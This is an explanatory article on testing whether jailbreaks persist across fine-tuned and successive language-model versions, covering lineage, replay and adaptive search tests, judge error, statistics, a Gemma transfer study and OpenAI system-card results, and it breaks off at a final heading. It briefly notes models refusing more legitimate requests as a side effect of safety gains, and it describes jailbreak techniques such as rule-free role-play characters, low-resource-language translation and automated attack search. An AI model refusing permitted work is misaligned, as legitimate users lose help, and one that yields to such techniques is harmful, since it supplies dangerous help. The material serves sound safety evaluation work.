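# Tracing a shared jailbreak across fine-tuned versions of a language model

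## What does it mean for two model versions to share a jailbreak?

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model give help that its developers trained it to withhold. Two versions of a model share a jailbreak when the same input works on both. The versions may be a released model and another company's customised copy of it, or a product and the release that replaced it. Anyone fixing the failure needs to know why both versions have it, because a flaw in copied weights, a flaw in reused training data and a gap in a filter outside the model each need a different fix.

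### How a model learns to refuse

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, typically billions of numbers that training adjusts step by step. During pretraining, the network learns to predict huge quantities of text from the web and other sources. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any document but does not yet act as an assistant. All later training is called post-training. Anthropic describes training its Claude models in the same two stages.

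Developers freely combine several methods in post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, they continue training the model on example requests paired with good answers. In preference training, people or other models compare several answers to a prompt, and training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, each attempt receives a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Anthropic's *Model training notice* describes reviewers who rate several responses to one prompt for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy, and those ratings are then used in reinforcement learning. OpenAI says in its safety documentation for GPT-5.6 that its models learn to reason through reinforcement learning.

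Refusal training is post-training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports that the model was post-trained partly on demonstrations of correct refusals. A base model has no trained refusals to get around, so strictly speaking nobody can jailbreak it. Developers also save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one point in training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions such checkpoints, along with a "helpful-only" version that has no safeguards.

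To measure a jailbreak, testers run it and have a judge, either a person or another model, decide whether each response counts as a success. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that draw a response judged both non-refusing and harmful. If the judge gives attempt *i* a score J*ᵢ* of 1 for success and 0 for failure, then over *N* attempts

ASR = (J₁ + J₂ + … + J*ₙ*) / N, with n = N.

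The non-refusal rate is a looser measure. It is the share of attempts that the model does not refuse, whether or not the answer is harmful. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, record this rate for every prompt in a large set and call the resulting list a model's vulnerability profile. Two models can have the same average rate but very different profiles.

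### Parents, siblings and successors

Lineage is the record of which model's weights each version started from. The closest relation is between a parent and its fine-tuned child, which is made by copying the parent's weights and training them further, often for a narrower job such as customer service or writing code. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) studies this case, with a publicly released parent and children that other companies keep private. The paper calls the parent "pretrained", although the parents it considers have already had safety training. "Source model" is a safer term because it doesn't imply anything about whether the parent has had safety training.

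Siblings are two models fine-tuned separately from the same starting weights, so neither descends from the other. A successor in name only is a new network that the developer pretrains from scratch and releases under the old product name. It uses none of its predecessor's weights, but its training may reuse much else, including the text corpus, the safety examples and the rewards.

We cannot tell from version numbers which of these relations holds. The summaries of training content that developers publish under the EU AI Act have a field for "model dependencies". In *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026), OpenAI states that the model "is not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model". The same sentence appears in *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). If these statements are accurate, GPT-5.5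 is not a fine-tune of GPT-5.2, even though the decimal might suggest a small update.

Google's point releases follow a different pattern. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* also states that its model has no parent, but *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) and *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) both list Gemini 3 Pro as the basis of their models, which would make 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash something like siblings. The later Flash models form a chain, each based on the one before it, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) and *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026).

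Even a statement that one model is "based on" another need not mean that anyone copied weights. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) applies the phrase to the whole Gemma 4 family, whose members differ in size. A 12-billion-parameter network cannot simply continue training from the weights of a 26-billion-parameter one, so the phrase must also cover some looser relationship. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) gives only "Not applicable" in its entry for Claude Opus 5.

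A single name can also cover more than one model. OpenAI published a safety document, *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, for a revision that kept its number. OpenAI also warns that its comparison figures for older models come from recent snapshots and may differ slightly from the figures it first published. A tester who records "GPT-5.6" without a date therefore hasn't fully identified the model tested.

### The model and the system around it

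People rarely use a model on its own. A deployed system adds a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the operator places before the user's text. It may also add classifiers, which are separate programs that inspect requests or answers and block some of them. The interface has rules too, such as how long a message may be or which tools the model may call. A new release can change any of these without changing the model's weights, or change only the weights.

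Two products can share one set of weights but have different safeguards, as Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 do. Anthropic offers Fable to the general public with extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and offers Mythos to vetted customers with some of those safeguards relaxed. If a jailbreak succeeded on Mythos and failed on Fable, a difference in weights could not be the reason. Anthropic also found that the safety instructions in the system prompt of its claude.ai website improved the model's handling of harmful requests. xAI likewise puts a fixed reminder of its safety policy before requests to Grok 4 Fast, and filters the inputs.

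For this reason, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat the configuration as part of what is being tested. In their notation, a system L answers a prompt P with L(P; φ), where φ stands for the system prompt, the temperature (which controls how random the replies are), the length limit and similar settings. If φ differs between two tests, that may be why their success rates differ.

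### Recurrence, inheritance and cause

Two successive releases share a jailbreak in the weakest sense, recurrence, if the same attack succeeds on both. Tests alone can establish recurrence if they are run under the same conditions on both releases.

Inheritance also means that the later version has the weakness because it started from the earlier version's weights. To support this claim, a tester needs to know the lineage and make a comparison with models outside it. Tan and colleagues made such a comparison and found that attacks built on a model's own source transfer to it better than attacks built on unrelated models.

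A causal claim goes further and identifies the cause of the shared jailbreak, such as a particular batch of dialogues in the fine-tuning data. The best way to support it is to retrain without the suspected cause and show that the jailbreak no longer works. A causal claim can be true even if the models didn't inherit the weakness, since two models from separate pretraining runs may share a jailbreak because their developer trained both on the same bad examples.

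*Pattern Enhanced Multi-Turn Jailbreaking* (2025), a study of attacks spread over several turns of conversation, reports that GPT models have nearly identical vulnerability profiles, with correlations around 0.9 for most combinations of attack pattern and harm category, and that Gemini models also resemble one another. It concludes that models in a family "inherit" their patterns because of shared architecture and training methods. That conclusion goes further than the correlations support, because they are evidence of recurrence but do not show that weights carried the weakness. In one of the study's own examples, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B have similar profiles even though neither is a plain fine-tune of the other, since they differ in size.

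A high correlation within a model family means little without a measured correlation between unrelated models to compare it with. Chang and colleagues found an average prompt-by-prompt correlation of 0.779 between small models that shared neither a pretraining run nor pretraining data, though all of them had received the same safety training. The two studies compute their correlations on different units, so the difference between their figures isn't meaningful.

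### Why the same role-play might keep working

A hypothetical case helps distinguish the possible explanations for a shared jailbreak. A company releases versions A, B and C of an assistant. A tester finds that version A gives harmful instructions when asked to play a character who has no rules. The same prompt works on B, and later on C. The tester knows the product names but not how the versions are related.

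The most obvious explanation is inherited weights. The company fine-tuned B from A and C from B, and the habit of staying in character no matter what may have persisted through both rounds. Reused data or rewards could produce the same result even if no weights were copied. Perhaps all three versions learned from the same set of creative-writing dialogues, or from a reward that always favoured staying in character. The training method could also be responsible. If the company always teaches refusal through short, direct requests, each version may fail to learn to refuse within long fictional set-ups, even if the specific requests differ each time.

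The cause may also be outside the weights, in a system prompt with an instruction for every version to be an enthusiastic storyteller. Or the role-play may exploit a weakness common to most language models, rather than one caused by anything unusual the company did.

The last possibility is measurement error, meaning that the jailbreak did not really work on all three versions. This mistake is easy to make with role-play, because a model can answer in character, avoid every stock refusal phrase and still give the user nothing useful. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran a role-play attack, a nested science-fiction scene, against three open models with 50 requests each. A check for refusal phrases counted 66% of the 150 cases as successes, a language model following a stricter scoring guide counted 37.3%, and a trained classifier counted none. The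 gap was wider for attacks that translate the request into a language with little training data, with 96.0% counted as successes by refusal phrases and 2.7% by the scoring guide. The researchers read 50 of the final responses to these translation attacks, all from one model, and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English. Chang and colleagues' automated judge put the average non-refusal rate in their own profiles at 0.528, but an audit of its labels lowered the figure to 0.278.

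Judges also err in the other direction, by missing compliance. *The Missing Compliance Class*, a 2026 study of automated graders, includes role-play prompts, which assign the model a persona. In one of the study's two collections, the reference labels marked 29 responses to such prompts as compliant. A grader built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model detected 2 of the 29, one built on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model detected none, and gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, detected all of them. If the tester changed graders between B and C, the jailbreak could seem to disappear while the model's behaviour stayed the same.

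Three further tests would help distinguish between the explanations. The tester could try the prompt on a sibling of C that runs inside a different system, on an unrelated model from another developer, and on C's weights with the system prompt and classifiers removed. The table shows the results each explanation predicts if it is the only one that applies.

| Explanation | Sibling of C, in a different system | Unrelated model | C without its surrounding system |
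|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited weights | Works, unless the sibling's own training removed the weakness | Fails, or works much less often | Works |
| Reused data or rewards | Works if the sibling's training included them | Fails, unless its developer used the same material | Works |
| Same training method | Works if the sibling's training used the method | Works where its developer uses the method | Works |
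| Same surrounding system | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Weakness common to most models | Works | Works | Works |
| Measurement error | The same judge reports success on similar answers | The same judge reports success on similar answers | The reported success persists until a better judge reads the answers |

If the jailbreak works on the sibling, the tester cannot tell whether copied weights or reused data are responsible, because the sibling shares both C's early weights and the data that shaped them. Separating the two requires a model from a second pretraining run on the same data, which is rare because pretraining is expensive. The unrelated model is more useful. If the same role-play works on it just as often, an explanation specific to the company becomes much less plausible.

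Removing the surrounding system gives a clear answer only when that system provokes the failure, as the storytelling prompt does. A classifier that overlooks fiction lets the harmful answer through but does not produce it, so C would still fail without the classifier, and the weakness in the weights would need a separate explanation. The tester also needs to leave C's refusal training in place. A helpful-only version would answer the harmful request with or without the role-play, so the tester could not tell whether the role-play made any difference.

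The explanations can also combine. B might have inherited the weakness from A, while C, which the company pretrained from scratch, was vulnerable to the role-play because most models are. Outsiders will often struggle to check this because they can use a closed model only through the developer's system. Some have more access. For example, Anthropic has outside evaluators test versions of its models with harmlessness training, versions without it, or both.

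## How is an old jailbreak retested on a new version?

The simplest way to check whether a jailbreak still works after an update is a replay test, in which testers store attacks that worked on one version and run them unchanged on another. Replays need few resources and are easy to repeat, but they only cover wordings that somebody has already found. Testers therefore also need an adaptive test, in which they search for new attacks on the new version within a stated budget.

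### Keeping everything else the same

To replay a jailbreak, the tester stores the exact text of each attack, including any earlier turns of the conversation, and runs it on both versions with the same system prompt, sampling settings and judge, so that only the version changes.

The tester should also specify each model by its dated snapshot rather than its product name. In February 2024, the name "gpt-3.5-turbo" automatically switched from OpenAI's June 2023 snapshot to its January 2024 one. Liu, Cong and colleagues (2023) were running weekly tests under that name for *Robustness Over Time*, and several of their scores jumped in the week of the switch.

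*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a benchmark that publicly archives the text of successful jailbreaks so that later researchers can rerun them. The benchmark also accepts adaptive attacks.

The requests inside the attacks need checking too. Chouldechova and colleagues found a request for tips on using adult dating apps in a published set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts. They judged that answering the ten prompts filed under political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, might break it in seven and would not break it in two. With prompts like these, a new version that refuses harmless questions more often would look safer than the old one.

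### How many attempts are enough?

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a jailbreak may work on one attempt and fail on the next. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

If a jailbreak works 2% of the time, a tester who tries it once has a 98% chance of seeing it fail and may well record it as fixed. A user who tries it 100 times has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. The tester needs 149 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once.

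A jailbreak that never succeeds in a retest may still have a small success rate. If the true rate were 1%, the chance that 300 independent trials would all fail is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A tester who sees no successes in 300 such trials can therefore rule out rates much above 1% at the usual 95% confidence level, but not a rate just below 1%. As a rule of thumb, after *N* trials with no successes, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*N*. A jailbreak with a 1% success rate would work at least once for 63% of users who tried it 100 times.

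If the tester ran one prompt 300 times, the limit applies to that prompt. If the tester ran 300 different prompts once each, the limit applies only to their average success rate, and one of them could still work half the time. The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. At temperature zero, a model gives nearly the same answer each time it receives the same prompt, so the tester learns little more from 100 attempts than from one.

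Two versions with the same average success rate can also behave differently under repeated attempts. Suppose that on version A two prompts out of 100 always work and the rest never do, while on version B every prompt works 2% of the time. Both versions have an average success rate of 2% per attempt, but after 100 attempts at each prompt, only two prompts have worked at least once on version A, compared with about 87 on version B. Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder form of this effect in two Llama 2 chat models. Raising the temperature left the average success rate of a single attempt at around 20% over most of the range, but it gave more prompts a small chance of success, so a larger share worked at least once in 49 attempts.

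Testers can't compare an attack success rate based on one attempt per request with a rate based on many. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison in which one attack method had a success rate of 0.89 and another had 0.31. The first method had 392 attempts at each request, and the second had one. With 392 attempts, a 1% chance of success per attempt becomes a 98% chance of at least one success. The researchers also sent unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The published single-attempt figure for the same requests was 31%, though it came from a different judge. If a developer reported results from many attempts for an old release and single attempts for a new one, the new release could appear much safer even if the model hadn't changed.

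### Comparing two versions prompt by prompt

Because a replay sends the same prompts to both versions, the tester can compare the results in pairs. Suppose a tester runs 200 stored attacks once on each version and gets these results:

| | Works on the new version | Fails on the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Works on the old version | 30 | 30 |
| Fails on the old version | 14 | 126 |

The jailbreak's success rate falls from 30% (60 of 200 prompts) on the old version to 22% (44 of 200) on the new one. The 156 prompts with the same result on both versions don't help to decide which version is weaker. Of the 44 prompts whose result changed, 30 stopped working and 14 started working. If the versions were equally vulnerable, a changed prompt would be equally likely to change in either direction, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 14 would occur about 2.3% of the time. This calculation is called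 McNemar's test.

If a tester compared 60 in 200 with 44 in 200 as if they came from separate sets of prompts, the p-value would be about 7%. A paired test is more precise because some requests are easier to jailbreak than others on any version, and pairing removes that variation. It does assume that the prompts are independent. If all 200 were small variations on one role-play script, they would provide far less evidence than 200 independent prompts.

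The tester should also read the 14 attacks that newly work, since the lower average conceals them. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a conceptual paper about deployed language-model systems in general, propose a drift statistic that brings out such changes:

D = the probability that version *t* and version *t* + 1 give different outcomes on the same request.

In the example, D is (30 + 14) / 200, or 22%. Drift can be high even when the success rate doesn't change. If 30 attacks had stopped working and another 30 had started, the success rate would have stayed at 30%, and D would have been 30%. Abbas and colleagues point out that an update may change outcomes for the better, so drift is not a failure in itself. Drift also doesn't include changes in an answer's content that leave its category the same. If the only categories were "answered" and "refused", an answer that went from vague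 to dangerously detailed would not count as drift.

Some drift is due to chance. A prompt that works 30% of the time will give different results on two runs of the same version 42% of the time, since 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. The tester can measure this background level by running the old version twice. Better still, the tester can sample every prompt many times on both versions and compare the counts. If a prompt worked 10 times in 50 on the old version and once in 50 on the new one, "still works" and "fixed" would both be misleading. Drift beyond the background level doesn't prove that the developer changed anything deliberately, since even two training runs on identical data can produce models that fail on different prompts.

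### Errors by the judge

Using the same judge for both versions doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because the judge may make different mistakes on each. Let α be the true success rate. Let TPR be the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failed attacks that the judge wrongly counts as successes. On average, the measured rate will be

ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

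Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two equally vulnerable systems, each with a true attack success rate (α) of 0.5. Their judge labels about 80% of the responses from each system correctly, but the measured success rates (ASR) are 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the judge detects 76% of real successes (TPR) and wrongly flags 16% of failures (FPR) on the first system, compared with 90% and 30% on the second. A tester who knew these error rates could calculate the true rate with α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR), which gives 0.5 for both systems.

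People have to label a sample of responses from each version by hand to measure the judge's error rates. An update often changes how a model declines requests, and a judge may misclassify responses in the new style. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier report that two kinds of judge often marked Claude 2.1's distinctive style of safe response as harmful, a mistake they rarely made with other models.

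False alarms matter most when real successes are rare, as they often are in a replay. If no attack works on a version (α = 0), the formula reduces to ASR = FPR, so a judge that wrongly flags 3% of failed attacks will produce a 3% success rate.

### Searching for new attacks

Replaying stored attacks can't show what an attacker would find by starting again on the new version. These attacks also become outdated. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), a project that turns published attacks into runnable code, warns that small or outdated collections miss newer ways of getting around a model's training.

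In an adaptive test, the tester fixes a budget, such as a number of queries to the target, and uses it to look for attacks that work. To compare versions, the tester has to run the same search with the same budget on the old version as well. Otherwise, a higher success rate on the new version might only mean that attack tools have improved since the old version's test. Combining the replay with the search gives four possible outcomes:

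| Replay of stored attacks | New search on the new version | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | The jailbreak recurs, and other wordings work too |
| Succeeds | Fails | The jailbreak recurs, and the search was too weak to find it |
| Fails | Succeeds | The old wording was patched, but the weakness was not |
| Fails | Fails | The new version resists this search at this budget |

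When the replay fails but the search succeeds, the tester needs to compare the new attack with the stored one. If the stored attack used role-play and the new one is a reworded role-play, the same weakness is still there. If the new attack translates the request into another language, the tester has found a weakness but hasn't shown that it is the old one. The tester can settle this by restricting part of the search to rewordings of the stored attack.

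When both tests fail to jailbreak the new version, that is good news for the developer, but a larger search budget or a different kind of attack might still succeed.

### The first comparisons across versions

Liu and colleagues began comparing versions in 2023 and later extended their study to successive GPT, Llama and Qwen models. They used three automated attack methods and reported how often each version rejected the attacks. Against GPTFuzz, which mutates jailbreak templates written by people, three successive versions of GPT-3.5 rejected 14.4%, 56.2% and 25.0% of attacks. Four versions of GPT-4 rejected 20.6%, 33.8%, 53.7% and 13.7%. GPT-4o improved steadily over three versions, from 21.9% to 55.0%.

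Results for the smaller Qwen models show that a test without jailbreaks can overstate how much a new version has improved. When the researchers sent harmful requests directly, the rejection rate rose from 25.0% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 model to 90.6% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. When they used PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt, the rate rose only from 16.2% to 18.1%.

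These figures come from models that are now several releases old, and it isn't clear whether the results come from replayed prompts or new searches. The researchers describe making their attacks on surrogate models, but PAIR normally refines its prompts using the target's own answers. "Rejection" is also a loose term here. The original 7-billion-parameter Llama, a base model with no refusal training, "rejected" 96.9% of the direct requests, probably because its output often failed to answer them.

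### Replay and search on four generations of Gemma

Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, ran both kinds of test on one model from each of four generations of Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models. The models were released between 2024 and 2026. Their sizes rise from 7 billion to 31 billion parameters, so the study can show that a jailbreak recurs between generations, but not that later models inherited it.

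Mitra searched for attacks with an evolutionary method called MAP-Elites, which keeps an archive of attacks arranged in a grid. Each cell holds the best attack found so far for one combination of strategy (such as role-play), text encoding and category of harm. In each round, the program alters and recombines stored attacks, sends the results to the target model, and replaces the attack in a cell whenever a new one scores higher. The harmful requests came from HarmBench, a public set of 400 harmful behaviours. Each search ran for 200 rounds with 50 attacks per round. Mitra ran the search three times on each model, using a different random seed (the starting number for a program's random choices) each time, which produced 12 archives.

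He then replayed every archive on the other three models, making 36 replays. A search took about four hours and a replay about eight minutes, so a tester might stop at the replay.

An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model scored every response from 0 to 1. A refusal got 0, an answer that was neither harmful nor relevant got 0.1, a relevant but harmless answer got 0.3, a harmful but irrelevant answer got 0.7, and a harmful and relevant answer got 1. Mitra counted a score of 0.7 or more as a success.

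The results form a transfer matrix. Each row is the generation the search used to produce the attacks, and each column is the generation that received them. The diagonal gives each model's result on attacks developed against it, and the other cells give the results for attacks replayed from other generations. The table below shows the main results, with standard deviations across the three seeds after "±".

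| | Gemma 1 (7B) | Gemma 2 (9B) | Gemma 3 (12B) | Gemma 4 (31B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success of attacks developed on this model | 21.3% ± 3.7 | 19.0% ± 10.6 | 33.7% ± 1.3 | 12.3% ± 4.2 |
| Non-refusal rate for the same attacks | 59.4% | 45.5% | 68.7% | 33.9% |
| Success of unmodified HarmBench requests | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |
| Success of attacks replayed from other generations | 4.7–7.9% | within 1.4–7.9% | 4.5–6.7% | 1.4–2.8% |

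Gemma 3 was the most vulnerable generation, but replaying the attacks developed on Gemma 2 would have made it look safer. Those attacks succeeded 19.0% of the time on Gemma 2 and no more than 6.7% of the time on Gemma 3. A new search on Gemma 3, with the same budget, found attacks that succeeded 33.7% of the time.

Mitra calculated the low transfer rates over whole archives, which include many attacks that never worked on the model they were developed on. Attacks developed on Gemma 3 succeeded on Gemma 4 in 2.4% of cases, but only 33.7% of them had worked on Gemma 3. So at most about 7% of the attacks that worked on Gemma 3 also worked on Gemma 4 (2.4 / 33.7), and the share is lower if some of the successes on Gemma 4 came from attacks that had failed on Gemma 3. This share is still low, but it is more useful to a developer who wants to know how many known jailbreaks still work.

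The comparison between the diagonal and the replays is also somewhat uneven. Each search kept the attacks that scored highest on its own target, including any whose answers the judge wrongly rated as harmful. Replayed attacks were not selected this way on the new model. Part of the drop may therefore come from the search fitting one model and one judge, rather than from any difference in safety between generations. Mitra also ran the models at temperature zero, with one response per attack, so the study would miss many jailbreaks that work only occasionally at ordinary settings.

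The averages don't show the large changes within individual categories of harm. Cybercrime attacks succeeded 70.4%, 47.2% and 83.3% of the time on the first three generations, and 1.9% of the time on Gemma 4. The success rate of misinformation attacks rose from 16.7% on Gemma 2 to 79.6% on Gemma 3, and was still 52.8% on Gemma 4, the safest generation overall.

Different seeds sometimes produced very different results. In the copyright category on Gemma 4, two searches ended with a success rate of 2.8% and the third with 69.4%. A tester who ran only one search could easily have reported that Gemma 4 had almost no weakness there. Adaptive tests therefore need repeating, as single prompts do.

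### The November 2026 correction

The figures above come from a corrected version dated November 2026. In the first version, *Cross-Generational Transfer of Adversarial Attacks Reveals Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment in LLMs* (2026), Mitra counted every response that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack, so a relevant but harmless answer, scored 0.3, counted the same as a dangerous one.

This made the models look two to three times as vulnerable to attacks developed on them, and it overstated transfer between generations by a factor of 6 to 16. The first version reported 44–46% transfer into Gemma 3, but the corrected figure is 4.5–6.7%. It also reported a 100% success rate for copyright attacks on every generation, but the corrected rates range from 15.7% to 34.3%.

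The correction weakens the study's evidence that jailbreaks persist across generations. In the original figures, nearly half of the attacks developed on other generations still worked on Gemma 3, which suggested a lasting weakness shared across the family. Mitra had also found that similar kinds of attack succeeded on Gemma 3 regardless of the generation they were developed on, with an overlap of 0.66 to 0.75, where 1 means identical sets. Under the stricter definition, the overlap falls to between 0.20 and 0.35. The main thing the generations share is a tendency to respond without refusing, and few of those responses are harmful.

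Mitra also now gives less weight to the low transfer from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4. He had taken it as a sign that Gemma 4's safety gains went beyond known attacks, but harmful attacks rarely transfer between any two generations.

He also withdrew the study's claims of statistical significance. In the first version, *p* was 0.030 for the rise from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 and 0.032 for the fall from Gemma 1 to Gemma 2. A *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the models were really equal. Both figures came from a programming error in how the test compared decimal numbers.

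With three seeds per model, no difference could be significant at the usual 0.05 level. Six results can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, and in two of these every result in one group is higher than every result in the other, so the smallest possible *p*-value is 2/20, or 0.10. Comparing Gemma 3 with either Gemma 2 or Gemma 4 gives this minimum, since Gemma 3's lowest result (32.9%) is higher than the highest result for either of them (30.6% and 14.8%). The supposed improvement from Gemma 1 to Gemma 2 is no longer apparent (*p* = 0.80).

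The stricter definition is harder to apply because harm is harder to judge than refusal. Mitra used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to check the smaller judge's labels on 52 responses. In 96.2% of cases, the two judges agreed on whether the tested model had refused. Of the 46 responses that the smaller judge had labelled harmful, the larger one agreed on 34 (74%), including 18 of 21 on cybercrime but only 5 of 10 on copyright.

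Their overall agreement on harm, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.15, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa tends to be low when nearly all items have the same label, as they did here because Mitra had picked responses with high scores. That selection also means the check can't show how many harmful responses the smaller judge missed. The check didn't measure the judge's false alarms on replayed attacks either, and a false-alarm rate of a few per cent there would be enough to produce the whole transfer rate.

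The order of the generations is more reliable than the exact percentages. Gemma 3 ranks worst and Gemma 4 best by harmful success, by non-refusal and on unmodified requests. All three measures rely on the same small judge, but the non-refusal rate depends only on its judgement of whether the model refused, which the larger model almost always confirmed.

### Why Gemma 3 did worse

Mitra suggests that adding image input may explain Gemma 3's higher rate. Gemma 3 was the first generation to accept images as well as text, and the changes to its architecture may have disrupted what earlier safety training had taught the model about text. But Gemma 4 also accepts images and has the lowest success rate of the four, so image input alone can't explain the higher rate.

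He lists three other explanations that his data do not rule out. Gemma 3's training data may have had an unusual mix, Google may have changed its preference training between generations, or the search may simply have more to find in a more capable model. There is some evidence against the last explanation, because Gemma 3 also gave harmful answers to unmodified requests about twice as often as Gemma 2, without any search. But a more capable model might also write answers that the judge is more likely to label harmful, so capability could still be part of the explanation.

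Mitra did not test these explanations because he had no access to the training details. A developer could test the first by training two models on the same safety data, one with image input and one without, and running the same search on both.

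## What do developers' and evaluators' tests show from one release to the next?

Developers have the access to training details that Mitra lacked. When they release a model, they usually publish a system card, a safety document that compares it with earlier models on their own tests. These comparisons can show whether an old jailbreak still works. They rarely show why, because a new release may change the weights, the training data and the surrounding safeguards at once.

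### Stored jailbreaks on OpenAI's models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a replay test on five models. OpenAI used attacker models, including one called GPT-Red, to write jailbreaks that would work on past GPT models. It kept a fixed set covering biology, violence and cybersecurity, and ran it on each model without the classifiers and other safeguards it uses in its products. The table shows the percentage of attacks that each model resisted. The 95% confidence intervals extend up to about five percentage points either way.

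| Stored jailbreaks | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3% | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.5% | 77.0% |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

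Many of these jailbreaks persisted from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 resisted 11.5% of the high-risk biology attacks and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 5.8%. Even if the two models resisted entirely different attacks, those would make up only 17.3% of the set, so at least 82.7% worked on both. The same calculation gives at least 77.6% for severe biology. It gives no minimum for cybersecurity, because each model resisted more than half of those attacks.

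This is good evidence of recurrence but not of inheritance, because the card doesn't say whether GPT-5.6 Sol started from GPT-5.5's weights. GPT-5.6 Sol's lower high-risk biology score also doesn't prove that it was the weaker model, because the attackers may have written more of those prompts to target it.

The jump to GPT-6 Astra is harder to interpret. OpenAI says it expected the older models to score badly because the attackers designed the prompts to beat them. This kind of selection can make a new model look safer when it isn't. Suppose two versions each fall to 10% of all attacks, and an attack's success on one is independent of its success on the other. If a tester keeps only the attacks that beat the old version, the old version will resist none of them and the new version will resist 90%. In Mitra's study, replayed attacks similarly made Gemma 3 look much safer than a new search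 did.

OpenAI also ran an adaptive test, which avoids most of this problem. Attackers talked with each model and changed their approach based on its answers. A model passed at *n* attempts only if it gave no unsafe help in any of them. Astra also did better than earlier models on this test, although OpenAI presents the results only as a chart.

A separate worry is that Astra might have learned to recognise the particular attackers used in its training. To check for this, OpenAI made sure that half of the stored test prompts came from an attacker it had kept out of training. Astra failed on 2.7% of the high-risk biology prompts. Even if every failure came from the unfamiliar attacker, Astra resisted at least 94.6% of that attacker's prompts. For cybersecurity, the equivalent minimum is 83.0%.

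OpenAI believes its robustness training explains Astra's high scores. *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* provides some indirect support, since OpenAI trained those two models "with similar methods" and they also improved. But OpenAI changed other things for Astra, including the mix of its pretraining data, and the jailbreak results don't include a version of Astra without the robustness training. OpenAI also warns that some of Luna's higher scores may come from refusing more often in general, even when requests are legitimate.

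### Tests with the safeguards switched on

OpenAI also tested Astra with its safeguards in place. It replayed historical jailbreaks, tried systematic variations on established attacks, and searched for new methods. The replays showed no material regressions. Neither the previously reported cyber jailbreaks nor the variations produced a successful exploit on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which models try to turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. The search for new methods found jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added mitigations for them.

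Variations on the old attacks also failed, so the new jailbreaks probably use different methods. However, a jailbreak could draw out some harmful help and still count as a failure on ExploitBench, which requires a working exploit.

OpenAI estimates that one part of the search took the equivalent of 200,000 hours on an A100, a processor widely used for AI, counting only the computation used by the model under attack. The searchers could also see Astra's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which ordinary users cannot. OpenAI gives no matching figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, so we can't tell whether new jailbreaks now take more computation to find.

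SecureBio, an outside evaluator, also compared the two models. With safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the biology requests that SecureBio thought a model should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also allowed fewer benign requests, 95.3% compared with 99%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from more cautious safeguards that also block more requests from legitimate users.

A system's safeguards can improve greatly while the underlying model changes little. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models. With safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 59.0% of the stored cyber jailbreaks and GPT-5.5 resisted 57.0%, a difference well within the margin of error. Someone who tested only the finished products could easily mistake the better safeguards for a fix to the model's weights.

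### Scores that got worse

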